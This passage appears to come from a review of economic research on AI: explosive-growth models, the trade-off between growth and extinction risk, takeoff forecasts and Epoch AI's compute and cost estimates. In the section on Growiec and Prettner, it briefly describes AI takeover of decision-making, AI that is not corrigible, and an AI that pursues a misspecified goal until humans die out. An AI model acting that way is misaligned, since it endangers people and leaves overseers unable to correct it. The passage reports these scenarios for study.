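| Research only, λ/β above 1 | Explodes in finite time | Probably stays above zero | Rise with output if the labor share holds |
| Both | Explodes in finite time in nearly every case | Falls toward zero | Uncertain |

Automating production has the more certain effect on growth. Natural resources, which earn less than 5 percent of income today, would limit that growth less than one might expect. If their share stayed at 5 percent and capital received the rest, technology improving 1 percent a year would support growth of 20 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent when capital's share is a third.

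The effect of machines on wages depends heavily on how closely they can substitute for workers. Machines that differ slightly from workers still need some human help, which becomes more valuable as machines become abundant, while perfect substitutes need none. Even without a shortage of resources, better robots can lower wages by drawing investment away from the equipment that people use. If equipment earns a third of income in the sector that employs people, wages there rise only when that sector's technology improves more than half as fast as the robots do.

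If λ/β is one-third, automating only research does less in the long run, raising steady growth in technology from one-third to one-half of the population growth rate. The transition could still be dramatic. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips available in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, about as many researchers as the world has now. That capacity has been doubling every ten months.

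With λ/β above 1, automated research could explode on its own, but several things could stop it. Some experiments have to happen one after another. AI systems may need data that only real economic activity generates. An inventor profits only until someone invents something better, so firms won't invest if they expect that to happen too soon. In a model by Aghion and colleagues, partly automating research slows growth because AI speeds up one stage of innovation, which shortens the monopoly a firm would earn by investing in the other stage.

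If machines can replace people in both production and research, these feedback loops reinforce each other. Growth then explodes for any positive β, unless scarce natural resources or some limit on research itself prevents it. Trammell and Korinek think that automating research alone might lead to automating production too, because faster research would mean that machines able to do everyone else's work are invented sooner.

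## Global priorities research and the trade between growth and extinction risk

The growth theorists worked out how fast an economy run by machines might grow, but left out the chance that the machines would end it. Several of the economists who studied this trade-off between growth and extinction risk worked in or around *global priorities research*, the academic study of which problems most deserve the world's attention. The field grew out of effective altruism, a movement that aims to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible.

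### The Global Priorities Institute

Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which opened in 2018, drew on philosophy, economics and psychology to study how to do the most good in impartial terms. Several of its philosophers, including William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, argued that doing the most good means giving great weight to people not yet born.

For economists, that argument depends on the pure discount rate, the rate at which welfare counts for less merely because it comes later. At 2 percent a year, a person's welfare two centuries from now counts for less than 2 percent of the same welfare today. If the rate is zero, it counts in full. In that case, according to the guide *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss) is probably among the best things to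 work on.

Much of the institute's economics research was on discounting and population ethics. Its economics list has only five papers under AI, including Trammell and Korinek's review of growth models and a paper by Charles Jones. Trammell and Jones were both research affiliates. The institute also held 20 workshops and ran a summer fellowship. Its predoctoral program in economics lists fourteen placements, at universities including Stanford, MIT and Chicago. The institute closed at the end of July 2025, and Trammell now works at Stanford.

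The institute's best-known paper on growth and risk received funding from Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who now runs an AI investment fund, posted the first draft as *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* while a summer fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute. Trammell mentored him and later became his coauthor.

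### Growing through a time of perils

In the 2020 version, Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity may be living in a "time of perils," advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Faster growth would raise the danger at first but lower the total danger over the whole future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner rebuilt the argument in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), starting with a model that contains no economics.

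Let δ(A) be the yearly chance of catastrophe at technology level A. The chance of surviving forever is e^(−X), where X is the total risk along the way:

X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

Faster growth means less time at each dangerous level of technology. Suppose technology has to pass through a stage where the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year, after which the risk disappears. If that stage lasts 200 years, humanity has an 82 percent chance of surviving it. At twice the speed, the chance is 90 percent. If progress stops partway, the yearly risk never goes away and catastrophe is eventually certain. If no safe stage follows, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so going faster doesn't lower the chance of survival.

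This gives no reason to expect a safe region. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore added a planner who can give up consumption for safety:

C = A x and δ = δ̄ A^α x^β

The planner keeps a share x of the consumption C that technology makes possible and gives up the rest through safety spending or bans on risky technology. The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of danger. If α is above zero, better technology increases the danger when policy stays the same. If β is above α, a society that holds its consumption steady and puts all further progress into safety can still reduce the danger.

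Whether the planner wants to do so depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, called log utility, every doubling of consumption is worth the same. At γ = 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the last, and no amount of consumption can raise a person's welfare above a fixed ceiling. When γ is above 1, a rich society eventually gains so little from more consumption that it keeps spending more on safety, and the danger falls toward zero. The danger therefore rises and then falls over time, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. When γ is 1 or below, catastrophe is certain in the long run.

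In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, γ is 1.5, technology grows 2 percent a year, α is 1 and β is 2. Extinction risk is 0.1 percent a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent, and a sudden jump of ten years' worth of technological progress raises it by 0.7 percentage points. Their formulas imply that the annual risk eventually falls by only 0.4 percent a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. Consumption growth meanwhile settles at 0.8 percent a year, with the rest of progress going to safety. They stress that growth lowers risk in this model partly by bringing severe regulation sooner.

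### When AI is the danger

The result is strongest for *state risk*, the danger of living with a technology that already exists, such as nuclear weapons. Much of the worry about AI concerns *transition risk*, the danger of creating something new. If each advance carries a fixed chance of disaster, the speed of progress doesn't change the total risk, and stopping is the safest choice. If simultaneous advances are more dangerous than the same advances made one at a time, faster progress increases the risk.

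Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good policy widens the range of cases in which speed helps, but only once society has begun to pay for safety. They acknowledge that their formula makes this result more likely because it assumes that one safety effort can cover many experiments at once. That assumption fits monitoring wastewater for new viruses, but not safety equipment that every laboratory must buy.

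A second difficulty is that the model assumes everything speeds up together. In one of their own examples, danger grows with technology while protection improves on a fixed schedule, so speeding up technology alone can make catastrophe certain where survival had been possible. This is close to Ord's expectation that self-accelerating AI research would create risks faster than it reduced them. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the same family of growth models as a reason to favor safety over acceleration, and suggests that if transformative AI is near, spending a few years developing protective technologies first could be quite valuable.

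By the model's own numbers, a pause would add little risk from other dangers. If all of today's extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year came from dangers other than AI, waiting ten years would lower the chance of survival by about one percentage point. A pause that cut a one-time AI risk from 10 percent to below 9 percent would make up for that.

Policy may also be far from optimal, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that a bad enough policy failure could reverse their conclusion. They still put the burden of proof on those who want to slow down. In the revised abstract (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025), they say the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and "may easily be high," and they fault other models for treating stagnation as perfectly safe.

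### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Standing still is perfectly safe in Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, which asks how large a chance of extinction a society should accept for faster growth. In its simpler model, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, and each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Jones calls the risk figure "completely made up." Society should continue as long as

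δ v(c) ≤ g

where g is growth, δ is the yearly risk and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. With g/δ at 10, society should stop when v reaches 10.

How soon society stops depends on γ. Write c for consumption as a multiple of today's. Under log utility (γ = 1), v = 6 + ln c, so v reaches 10 when consumption has risen 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. At γ = 2, v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 57 percent higher than today. Society then stops after four and a half years, with a 4 percent risk of extinction over that time. At γ = 3, it stops after 2.4 years, with a 2 percent risk.

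If the risk is 2 percent a year, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society should never start using AI, even under log utility. The risk figure is made up, and doubling it from 1 to 2 percent changes the best policy from using AI for forty years to not using it at all.

Poorer people should be more willing to gamble, because their consumption is worth more to them relative to their lives. At γ = 2, someone with half the average American's consumption has a v of 2.5 and would accept the 2 percent risk that the average American refuses. But people can't each choose their own level of extinction risk, because everyone shares it.

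In Jones's second model, society faces a one-time extinction risk when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table shows the largest extinction risk worth taking if AI halves the death rate and if it doesn't.

| γ | Growth of 10% | Growth of 10%, half the deaths | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
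|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the row for γ = 2, even infinite wealth adds little to welfare because an average American already has a welfare of 6 out of a possible 7. After discounting, ordinary growth would supply half of the missing point. Infinite consumption would add only the other half, which is one-fourteenth of the maximum, so it isn't worth an extinction risk above 7.1 percent.

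The value of longer lives has no such ceiling. In this calculation, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy to 200 years and makes the future worth a third more, enough to justify an extinction risk of about 30 percent.

Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable extinction risk. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls toward zero as the discount rate does, because there is more to lose. If AI does lengthen lives, the acceptable risk can exceed 90 percent, even at γ = 3. In Jones's example, the lower death rate makes the future count for eleven times as much, partly because fewer deaths with the same birth rate mean more people.

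These large numbers are based on comparing AI now with no AI ever, and on assuming that the death rate stays at 1 percent forever if society declines AI. Jones acknowledges that waiting for safer AI may be better. With the second model's figures for γ = 2 (10 percent growth and half the deaths), a ten-year wait is worthwhile if it cuts the extinction risk from 10 percent to about 5 percent. The forum post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* also found, after a 2025 correction to its code, that some pause is optimal in certain cases.

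### What to spend on safety

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) assumes that someone will build the technology. The argument starts from the value of a statistical life, about $10 million, which US agencies use to decide which safety rules are worth their cost. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

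A rough version of the model multiplies three numbers. The risk is 1 percent, a remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, and spending 1 percent more on safety lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its level. The product suggests spending at least 1.8 percent of GDP on safety.

In the full model's baseline, the 1 percent risk arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. Optimal spending in the model is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which leaves a risk of 0.67 percent. If society also values one future generation the size of today's population, optimal spending rises to 29.5 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different inputs, the average is 8.1 percent, although in a third of them it is optimal to spend nothing. The economist Joshua Gans writes in *I think we will be ok* that the paper was at the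 center of a discussion among economists about superintelligent AI.

The baseline in this March 2025 draft is inconsistent, however. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, yet Jones values removing the avoidable half of the risk at only 0.6 years of GDP. The formula measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as one year.

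Counting the cost of spending in all ten years reduces optimal spending in the baseline to zero. Optimal spending becomes positive once the initial risk passes about 2.4 percent, and at 5 percent risk it is about 8 percent of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, though they weren't asked about the next ten years alone. With the original 1 percent risk, valuing one future generation also makes optimal spending positive, at about 5 percent of GDP a year. Large spending can still be justified, but it requires either a higher risk or some concern for future people, and Jones had argued that it required neither.

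### Several ways to go wrong

Jones treats extinction as a single event. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break it into steps. "P(doom)" is AI researchers' slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. Their formula is

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over decision-making, p₃ that its goals conflict with human flourishing, and p₄ that an AI with good goals is not *corrigible*, meaning its goals can't be corrected when circumstances change. If all four are one half, the probability of doom is 19 percent. Halving p₃ lowers this only to 16 percent, because many AIs that start with good goals still go wrong later.

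Growiec and Prettner model several of these failures as ordinary optimization problems. In one, the AI maximizes human consumption, but its definition of consumption leaves out something people need, such as fresh water. Supplying water uses resources and does not advance its goal, so the AI supplies none, and humans go extinct even though the AI is not hostile to them.

They conclude that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and would often prefer not to build the AI if the risk can't be brought to zero. As in Jones's work, this conclusion can reverse if welfare has no ceiling. It also depends on their assumption that explosive growth requires an AI takeover, because human decision-makers would otherwise hold the economy back. Under that assumption, a society that keeps control gets only moderate growth, and extreme wealth is possible only in scenarios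 that also risk extinction. If people could keep control and still grow very fast, there would be much less reason to risk a takeover.

### Future generations and unknown odds

A commenter on the forum post *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* objected that *The A.I. Dilemma* misses the true arguments against extinction and so greatly overvalues options that risk it. The paper counts people born later but discounts them, and it treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, even though the latter leaves survivors who can have descendants. Jones notes that many people would disagree.

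How much future generations add to the value of preventing extinction now depends on the risk in later centuries. If every century carries a 20 percent risk of extinction, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries on average, and removing this century's risk raises that to five. If the risk is 50 percent, removing this century's risk raises the average from one century to two. The gain is one century in either case, because the later risks remain.

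The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, argues on such grounds that pessimism about extinction greatly lowers the value of preventing it. Pessimists can avoid this conclusion if humanity is in a time of perils, after which the danger drops. Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils, according to a *Summary* of his paper, but objects that the 2020 model ties risk to consumption, when technology probably drives the worst dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later model ties risk to technology, and they believe the objection doesn't apply to it.

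The probabilities are a harder problem. Growiec and Prettner list expert estimates of p(doom) that range from zero to almost 100 percent. Jones's simulations cover a range of risks, but each one calculates the best spending for a planner who knows the true values, and the 8.1 percent is the average of those results. A real government has to choose one budget without knowing those values.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds a model around one of the unknowns, the productivity of safety research. A regulator wants to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe near 1 percent and delay AI by at most a year. In Gan's scenario, which takes its figures from a forecasting group's judgments, the final AI model would be 57 times too dangerous without protection. A laboratory using all its computing power for safety research could halve the danger every 2.9 months, so it would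 need about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is only half as productive as that, no policy can meet both goals. Gan notes that nobody has measured how productive it is.

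## Takeoff models at Open Philanthropy, 2020 to 2023

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funds AI safety work alongside causes such as farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness. How much of its money should go to AI depended partly on when transformative AI would arrive, so its staff tried to forecast that.

The main forecast in 2020 was Biological Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's draft report based on trends in computing power. Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on gross world product (GWP), the output of the whole world economy. It would make GWP grow 20 to 30 percent a year, roughly ten times as fast as today. She put the chance of this at about 50 percent by 2050 and 80 percent by 2100, according to Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*

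Under this definition, Cotra's dates had to be wrong if there were good reasons to expect 3 percent growth until 2100. David Roodman and Tom Davidson investigated for Open Philanthropy whether such reasons existed. Both used economists' models, and Davidson asked economists to review his work.

### Roodman's curve

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, used estimates of GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The first is $1.6 billion a year in 1990 dollars, or four million people living on $400 each. The last is $73.6 trillion. Exponential growth fits the series badly, because the economy tended to grow faster as it got bigger. A power law fits much better. Two points on Roodman's line imply roughly this equation, where t is the year:

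Y = $30.7 quadrillion × (2047 − t)^(−1.8)

Each doubling takes 68 percent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time and output reaches infinity in 2047.

A curve like this also follows from fairly ordinary growth theory. In Robert Solow's standard model, technology improves at a fixed rate however rich a society is. Roodman instead let people invest output in technology, as they do in factories. His example starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, which produce one unit of output. When every stock doubles, output quadruples, because there are twice as many inputs and each is twice as productive. Investment then quadruples too, which triples every stock from two units to six and raises output ninefold, to 36.

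Roodman added random shocks only to the simple power law, not to this model with several inputs. He simulated 10,000 histories, hoping randomness would make infinity avoidable, but starting from 2019, the median date of the explosion was still 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance of never exploding was 1 in 10^69.

That probability depends on the equation being right, and there are signs that it isn't. Roodman repeatedly fitted the model to data up to some date and forecast the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, while the four figures since 1990 were low. The curve also implies growth of more than 6 percent a year in 2019, about twice the actual rate. Restarting it from 3 percent growth moves the date when output becomes infinite to about 2080.

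Roodman took the infinities in his models as a sign that the economy is unstable in the long run and might someday spike or plunge, and he thought AI was the most likely cause of a spike. He did not expect output to become infinite, because the time inventions take to spread is enough to keep it finite, and production also needs energy and natural resources. When he added a natural resource that production uses up to the model with several inputs, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed.

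### Davidson's case for explosive growth

Income per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady rate of roughly 2 percent a year since about 1900, which is hard to reconcile with a law of ever faster growth. Davidson offered one explanation for both the long acceleration and its end. Until about 1880, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Then people began having fewer children as they got richer, which ended this feedback loop. AI that could do any worker's job would restore it, because extra output could pay for more AI workers.

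Davidson calls an input *accumulable* if more output leads to more of it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give a condition for accelerating growth that uses the return to research:

return to research + d > 1

Here d is the percentage by which output rises when every accumulable input except technology rises by 1 percent. For the US economy, they put the return to research at about 0.32. If capital is the only such input, d is about 0.3, so d plus the return to research is about 0.62 and growth doesn't accelerate. If AI makes labor accumulable as well, d is close to 1, so the sum is about 1.32 and growth accelerates. Both cases assume that ideas get harder to find at the same rate.

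Some of Davidson's evidence for the link between people and ideas comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that had been isolated from one another. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. Davidson notes, however, that Eurasia may also have had better plants and animals to domesticate.

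Davidson defined explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year and gave it a probability of more than 10 percent this century. He put the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time above 30 percent, and the chance that it then causes explosive growth above one-third. These are minimums, but they are far below Cotra's 80 percent. Replacing his 30 percent with her 70 percent for human-level AI by 2080 raises the combined probability to only 23 percent. Davidson showed that economics doesn't rule out Cotra's forecast, but he didn't show that it supports her odds. He also found stagnation quite plausible, because slower population growth means slower growth in the number of researchers.

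### The economists' reviews

Benjamin Jones, who wrote the 2017 paper on AI and growth with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones, considered 30 percent growth very unlikely. Davidson had pointed out that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent, so another tenfold rise had some precedent. In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, Benjamin Jones objected that this ratio depends on how close to zero ancient growth was, and that the historical record reliably shows only a rise of about three percentage points. Davidson answered that the same reasoning would have led an economist in 1600 to dismiss 3 percent growth.

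Jones's main objection concerned bottlenecks. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine. Yet agriculture has shrunk from about half of GDP to a couple of percent, an example of Baumol's cost disease. Self-driving cars would replace drivers without getting passengers anywhere much faster. An AI physicist that needed a bigger particle collider would have to wait for people to build it.

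The two also disagreed about the size of the effect. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50 percent. Davidson got a fourfold rise in output at σ = 2/3, but he assumed the displaced workers stayed idle. In the model from Jones's 2017 paper, they move to the remaining tasks, so output rises eightfold at the same σ and at least doubles however low σ is. Even an eightfold gain would allow only eight years of 30 percent growth. Jones accepted that a decade at that rate was more plausible than sustained growth.

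He also expected doctors, lawyers and public-sector unions to resist being replaced. Davidson thought this would delay explosive growth but not prevent it, because a region that allowed automation would outgrow the others. Jones saw no sign that machine learning was close to taking over general cognitive work. That part of his case has dated badly, but his argument about bottlenecks doesn't depend on it.

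In *Comments on GWP Growth*, Korinek questioned which measure of output was supposed to grow. GDP measures what people consume and invest, so most of the energy and maintenance that AI systems use counts only as an intermediate input. Korinek imagined an island of humans selling oil to an island of AIs whose technology doubles every year. The humans get amazing services in return, but these are a small part of what they buy, and their own energy gets more expensive. In one of his central scenarios, human GDP stagnates during an AI takeoff.

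This objection matters more for AI safety than the dispute over 30 percent. If Korinek is right, AI could become powerful and dangerous without any surge in GDP, so growth would be a poor warning sign and a poor way to define transformative AI.

### From a fifth of cognitive work to all of it

The 2021 report was about how advanced AI would affect growth. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them.

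Like Cotra, Davidson measured progress by the computing power used in training. *Effective compute* is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so it rises tenfold if better algorithms get the same result from a tenth of the calculations. The *effective compute gap* is the effective compute needed to train AGI divided by the amount needed to train AI that can do the first 20 percent of tasks. In the forum post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's best guess for the gap was 10,000.

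In Davidson's model, AI speeds up its own development. Investment pays for more chips and bigger training runs, which produce AI that can do more tasks. Some of those tasks are in chip design and software research, so chips and software improve faster. The next AI can do still more, and its economic value attracts more investment. The headline result was a takeoff of about three years, with significantly superhuman AI less than a year later, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*.

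Effective compute has to grow more than twentyfold a year to cross the gap in three years. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that hardware prices halve every two and a half years and that software efficiency doubles every nine months. At those rates and with constant spending, effective compute would grow only 3.3-fold a year and take almost eight years to cross the gap. The rest of the growth has to come from extra investment and from research done by AI.

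The answer depends heavily on the size of the gap, which Davidson judged rather than measured. At a given pace, a gap of 100 would take half as long to cross as a gap of 10,000, and a gap of ten billion would take two and a half times as long as a gap of 10,000. Ten billion is the largest plausible figure anyone had suggested, according to Erdil and Besiroglu. The return to AI research matters too, and most attempts to estimate it directly came later.

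The framework's forecasts are now out of date because its starting values for chips, software and training runs come from the early 2020s. To illustrate software progress, Open Philanthropy supposed that one calculation with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. If software efficiency doubled every nine months, it would be worth about a hundred. The framework also didn't model training data separately. Davidson has since addressed that constraint in his 2026 article for Forethought, *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion (but they will slow it down)*.

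### Could anything hold growth back?

Ege Erdil worked at Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, and Tamay Besiroglu worked there and at MIT. Open Philanthropy funded their review of three arguments for explosive growth and nine against it.

One argument for explosive growth doesn't require technology to improve, because AI workers can multiply quickly enough without it. If the computing power to match a human brain costs $15,000, an economy that invests 20 percent of its output can grow 30 percent a year. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computation, which is a high but credible estimate, the economy would have to invest everything it produces to grow that fast. The calculation also leaves out robots. If each AI worker needed a $100,000 industrial robot, the required investment would be 83 percent of output.

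Governments could restrict large training runs or require human supervision in courts and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu doubted that such limits would last for decades, because the rewards for breaking them would be enormous and training keeps getting cheaper. They compared the limits to England's bans on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers, which smugglers evaded from the 1780s until the bans ended in the 1840s. But countries that feared the same AI disaster would have more reason to cooperate than England's rivals, who wanted to catch up with its commercial lead. A delay of a few years could also be valuable for safety, even if explosive growth came later in the century.

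Scarce physical inputs would eventually limit growth, but the limits on land and energy are distant. About a thousand times more solar energy reaches the Earth than people use, and buildings and cities cover only about 1.5 percent of habitable land. If output needed land and energy in fixed proportion, it could grow somewhat less than a hundredfold, which would take about 16 years at 30 percent a year. Capital might be harder to expand quickly. China sustained growth of about 10 percent a year while catching up with richer countries, and its best rate was about 15 percent, half of what explosive growth requires.

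People may always prefer that humans do some tasks, such as therapy, teaching or competitive chess. The table shows how much output could rise if workers moved to those tasks and AI supplied everything else in unlimited amounts.

| Share of tasks reserved for people | Rise in output, σ = 0.33 | Rise in output, σ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89-fold | 36,000-fold |
| 10% | 32-fold | 3,200-fold |
| 25% | 8-fold | 128-fold |

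Erdil and Besiroglu considered it realistic that 5 to 10 percent of tasks would be reserved for humans, with σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at about 0.7. The objection is stronger if people insist on humans for more tasks and are less willing to substitute between tasks. With half of all tasks reserved and σ at 0.33, output would less than triple. The same calculation applies if AI systems are too unreliable or poorly aligned to work without human supervision, since supervision is then a task that only people can do.

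If automation is slow enough, even a huge gain in output won't be explosive. A 10,000-fold rise over 80 years averages only 12 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu thought the transition would take at most 30 to 40 years, and the same rise over 35 years averages 30 percent a year.

They also expected most of the gain to come late, when automation removes the last bottlenecks. At σ = 0.5 and with plenty of machines, automating another 1 percent of all tasks each year adds about 2 percentage points to annual growth at first, 4 when half of all tasks are automated and 20 when nine-tenths are. This reply depends on automation continuing until every task is automated. If it stalls at 80 percent of tasks, annual growth never gets far above 10 percent at this pace of automation.

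Erdil and Besiroglu judged each of these four objections unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. After weighing all nine, they gave about even odds of explosive growth this century if AI can do most or all human work, and they called estimates below 20 percent unreasonably low. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* describes their review and Davidson's 2021 report as useful thought experiments with limited methods. The even odds do rest on judgment rather than on any equation in the review. Erdil and Besiroglu said that better evidence on the cost of capable robots or the economic value of superhuman intelligence could change their minds considerably.

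## Measuring compute, cost and investment at Epoch AI

Forecasts like Cotra's and Davidson's depend on how much computing power AI developers use, what they pay for it and how fast their software improves. Epoch AI, founded in 2022, publishes estimates of all three. People who disagree about when AGI will arrive can use these estimates to argue about narrower questions, such as how fast spending on chips is growing and how long that growth can continue.

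Some of Epoch's authors are economists, but many come from other fields. Andrei Potlogea, who helped build its model of the world economy, lectures in economics at the University of Edinburgh. Cheryl Wu, who cowrote its study of research spending, is an economics PhD student at Yale, while her coauthor Jean-Stanislas Denain studies the inner workings of neural networks. Trammell is affiliated with Epoch. Besiroglu and Erdil have left to start the company Mechanize.

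### Training runs and what they cost

The compute of a training run is the number of calculations it takes. If a developer doesn't publish this number, Epoch AI can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and the utilization, which is the share of top speed the chips reach. According to Epoch's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four- to sixfold. Epoch lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 calculations.

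The recent part of the trend is the least certain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed models have been limited since early 2025. The trend also has exceptions. OpenAI had typically increased training compute about a hundredfold with each generation of GPT, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5.

To turn calculations into dollars, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

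cost = calculations / (chip speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Nvidia's H800 chip can do at most 9.89 × 10^14 calculations a second. At 25 percent utilization and $2 an hour, a run of 10^25 calculations takes 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million.

The inputs are often rough. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The run cost $130 million if all three were at the low end and $1.2 billion if all three were at the high end.

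The dashboard shows training costs growing 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar growing 1.49-fold. Their product, 5.2, is close to the measured growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of that growth has therefore come from higher spending. Spending can't keep growing at this pace for long, because a run that cost $400 million in 2024 would cost more than $700 billion in 2030.

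The length of training runs has also grown about 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI expects it to reach about nine months around 2027. A company planning a longer run than that would do better to start later with better chips and algorithms. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so once they stop getting longer, developers would need to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

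### Experiments and final runs

Companies use most of their research compute for work other than the final training runs of released models, such as testing ideas at small scale, generating training data and training models that they never release.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
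| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The OpenAI figure comes from press reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute spread over "multiple years." Epoch took this to mean two years and counted $2 billion for 2024. Without that adjustment, the share for final runs would be 12 percent, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The figures for the two Chinese companies come from their IPO filings and Epoch's estimates of their training runs.

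Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai doesn't. The shares measure money rather than calculations, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs.

Epoch AI has a broader breakdown for Anthropic. Of about $9.7 billion in expenses in 2025, $4.1 billion went to compute for research and training and $2.7 billion to running models for customers. Only 30 percent went to staff and everything else.

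### Dividing progress between compute and algorithms

Researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency by comparing models from different years that perform equally well. If the newer model needed a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses prices instead, with data partly from Epoch. It finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. The gain was about threefold a year after adjusting for cheaper hardware and looking only at open models to remove the effect of competition.

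Growth accounting combines these estimates with the growth in compute. If compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. Growth rates that multiply become additive in logarithms, which gives the share due to algorithms:

ln 3 / (ln 5 + ln 3) = 1.10 / 2.71 = 41 percent

The other 59 percent comes from compute. The next table repeats the calculation for several efficiency estimates. The first four come from a collection by Cunningham and colleagues, and the last is from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training.

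| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Share due to algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, at frontier scale | 2.5× | 12.5× | 36% |
| Pretraining | 3× | 15× | 41% |
| All stages, 2025 estimate | 3.5× | 17.5× | 44% |
| All stages, 2026 estimate | 10× | 50× | 59% |
| Cheapest model to reach a given level | 60× | 300× | 72% |

The MIRI estimate combines Epoch's figures for training compute with scores on an index of model capabilities. It measures how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match a capability level already reached, which may be easier than advancing the frontier. A different method, cited by the forecaster Eli Lifland, gives algorithms only 5 to 40 percent of the credit.

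Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates almost tenfold, and that much of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. The contributions of algorithms and compute are also hard to separate. A University of Chicago team, writing for Epoch AI, found that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. If so, an algorithmic share of 41 percent doesn't mean that 41 percent of progress would continue without more compute.

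### Investment and a compute slowdown

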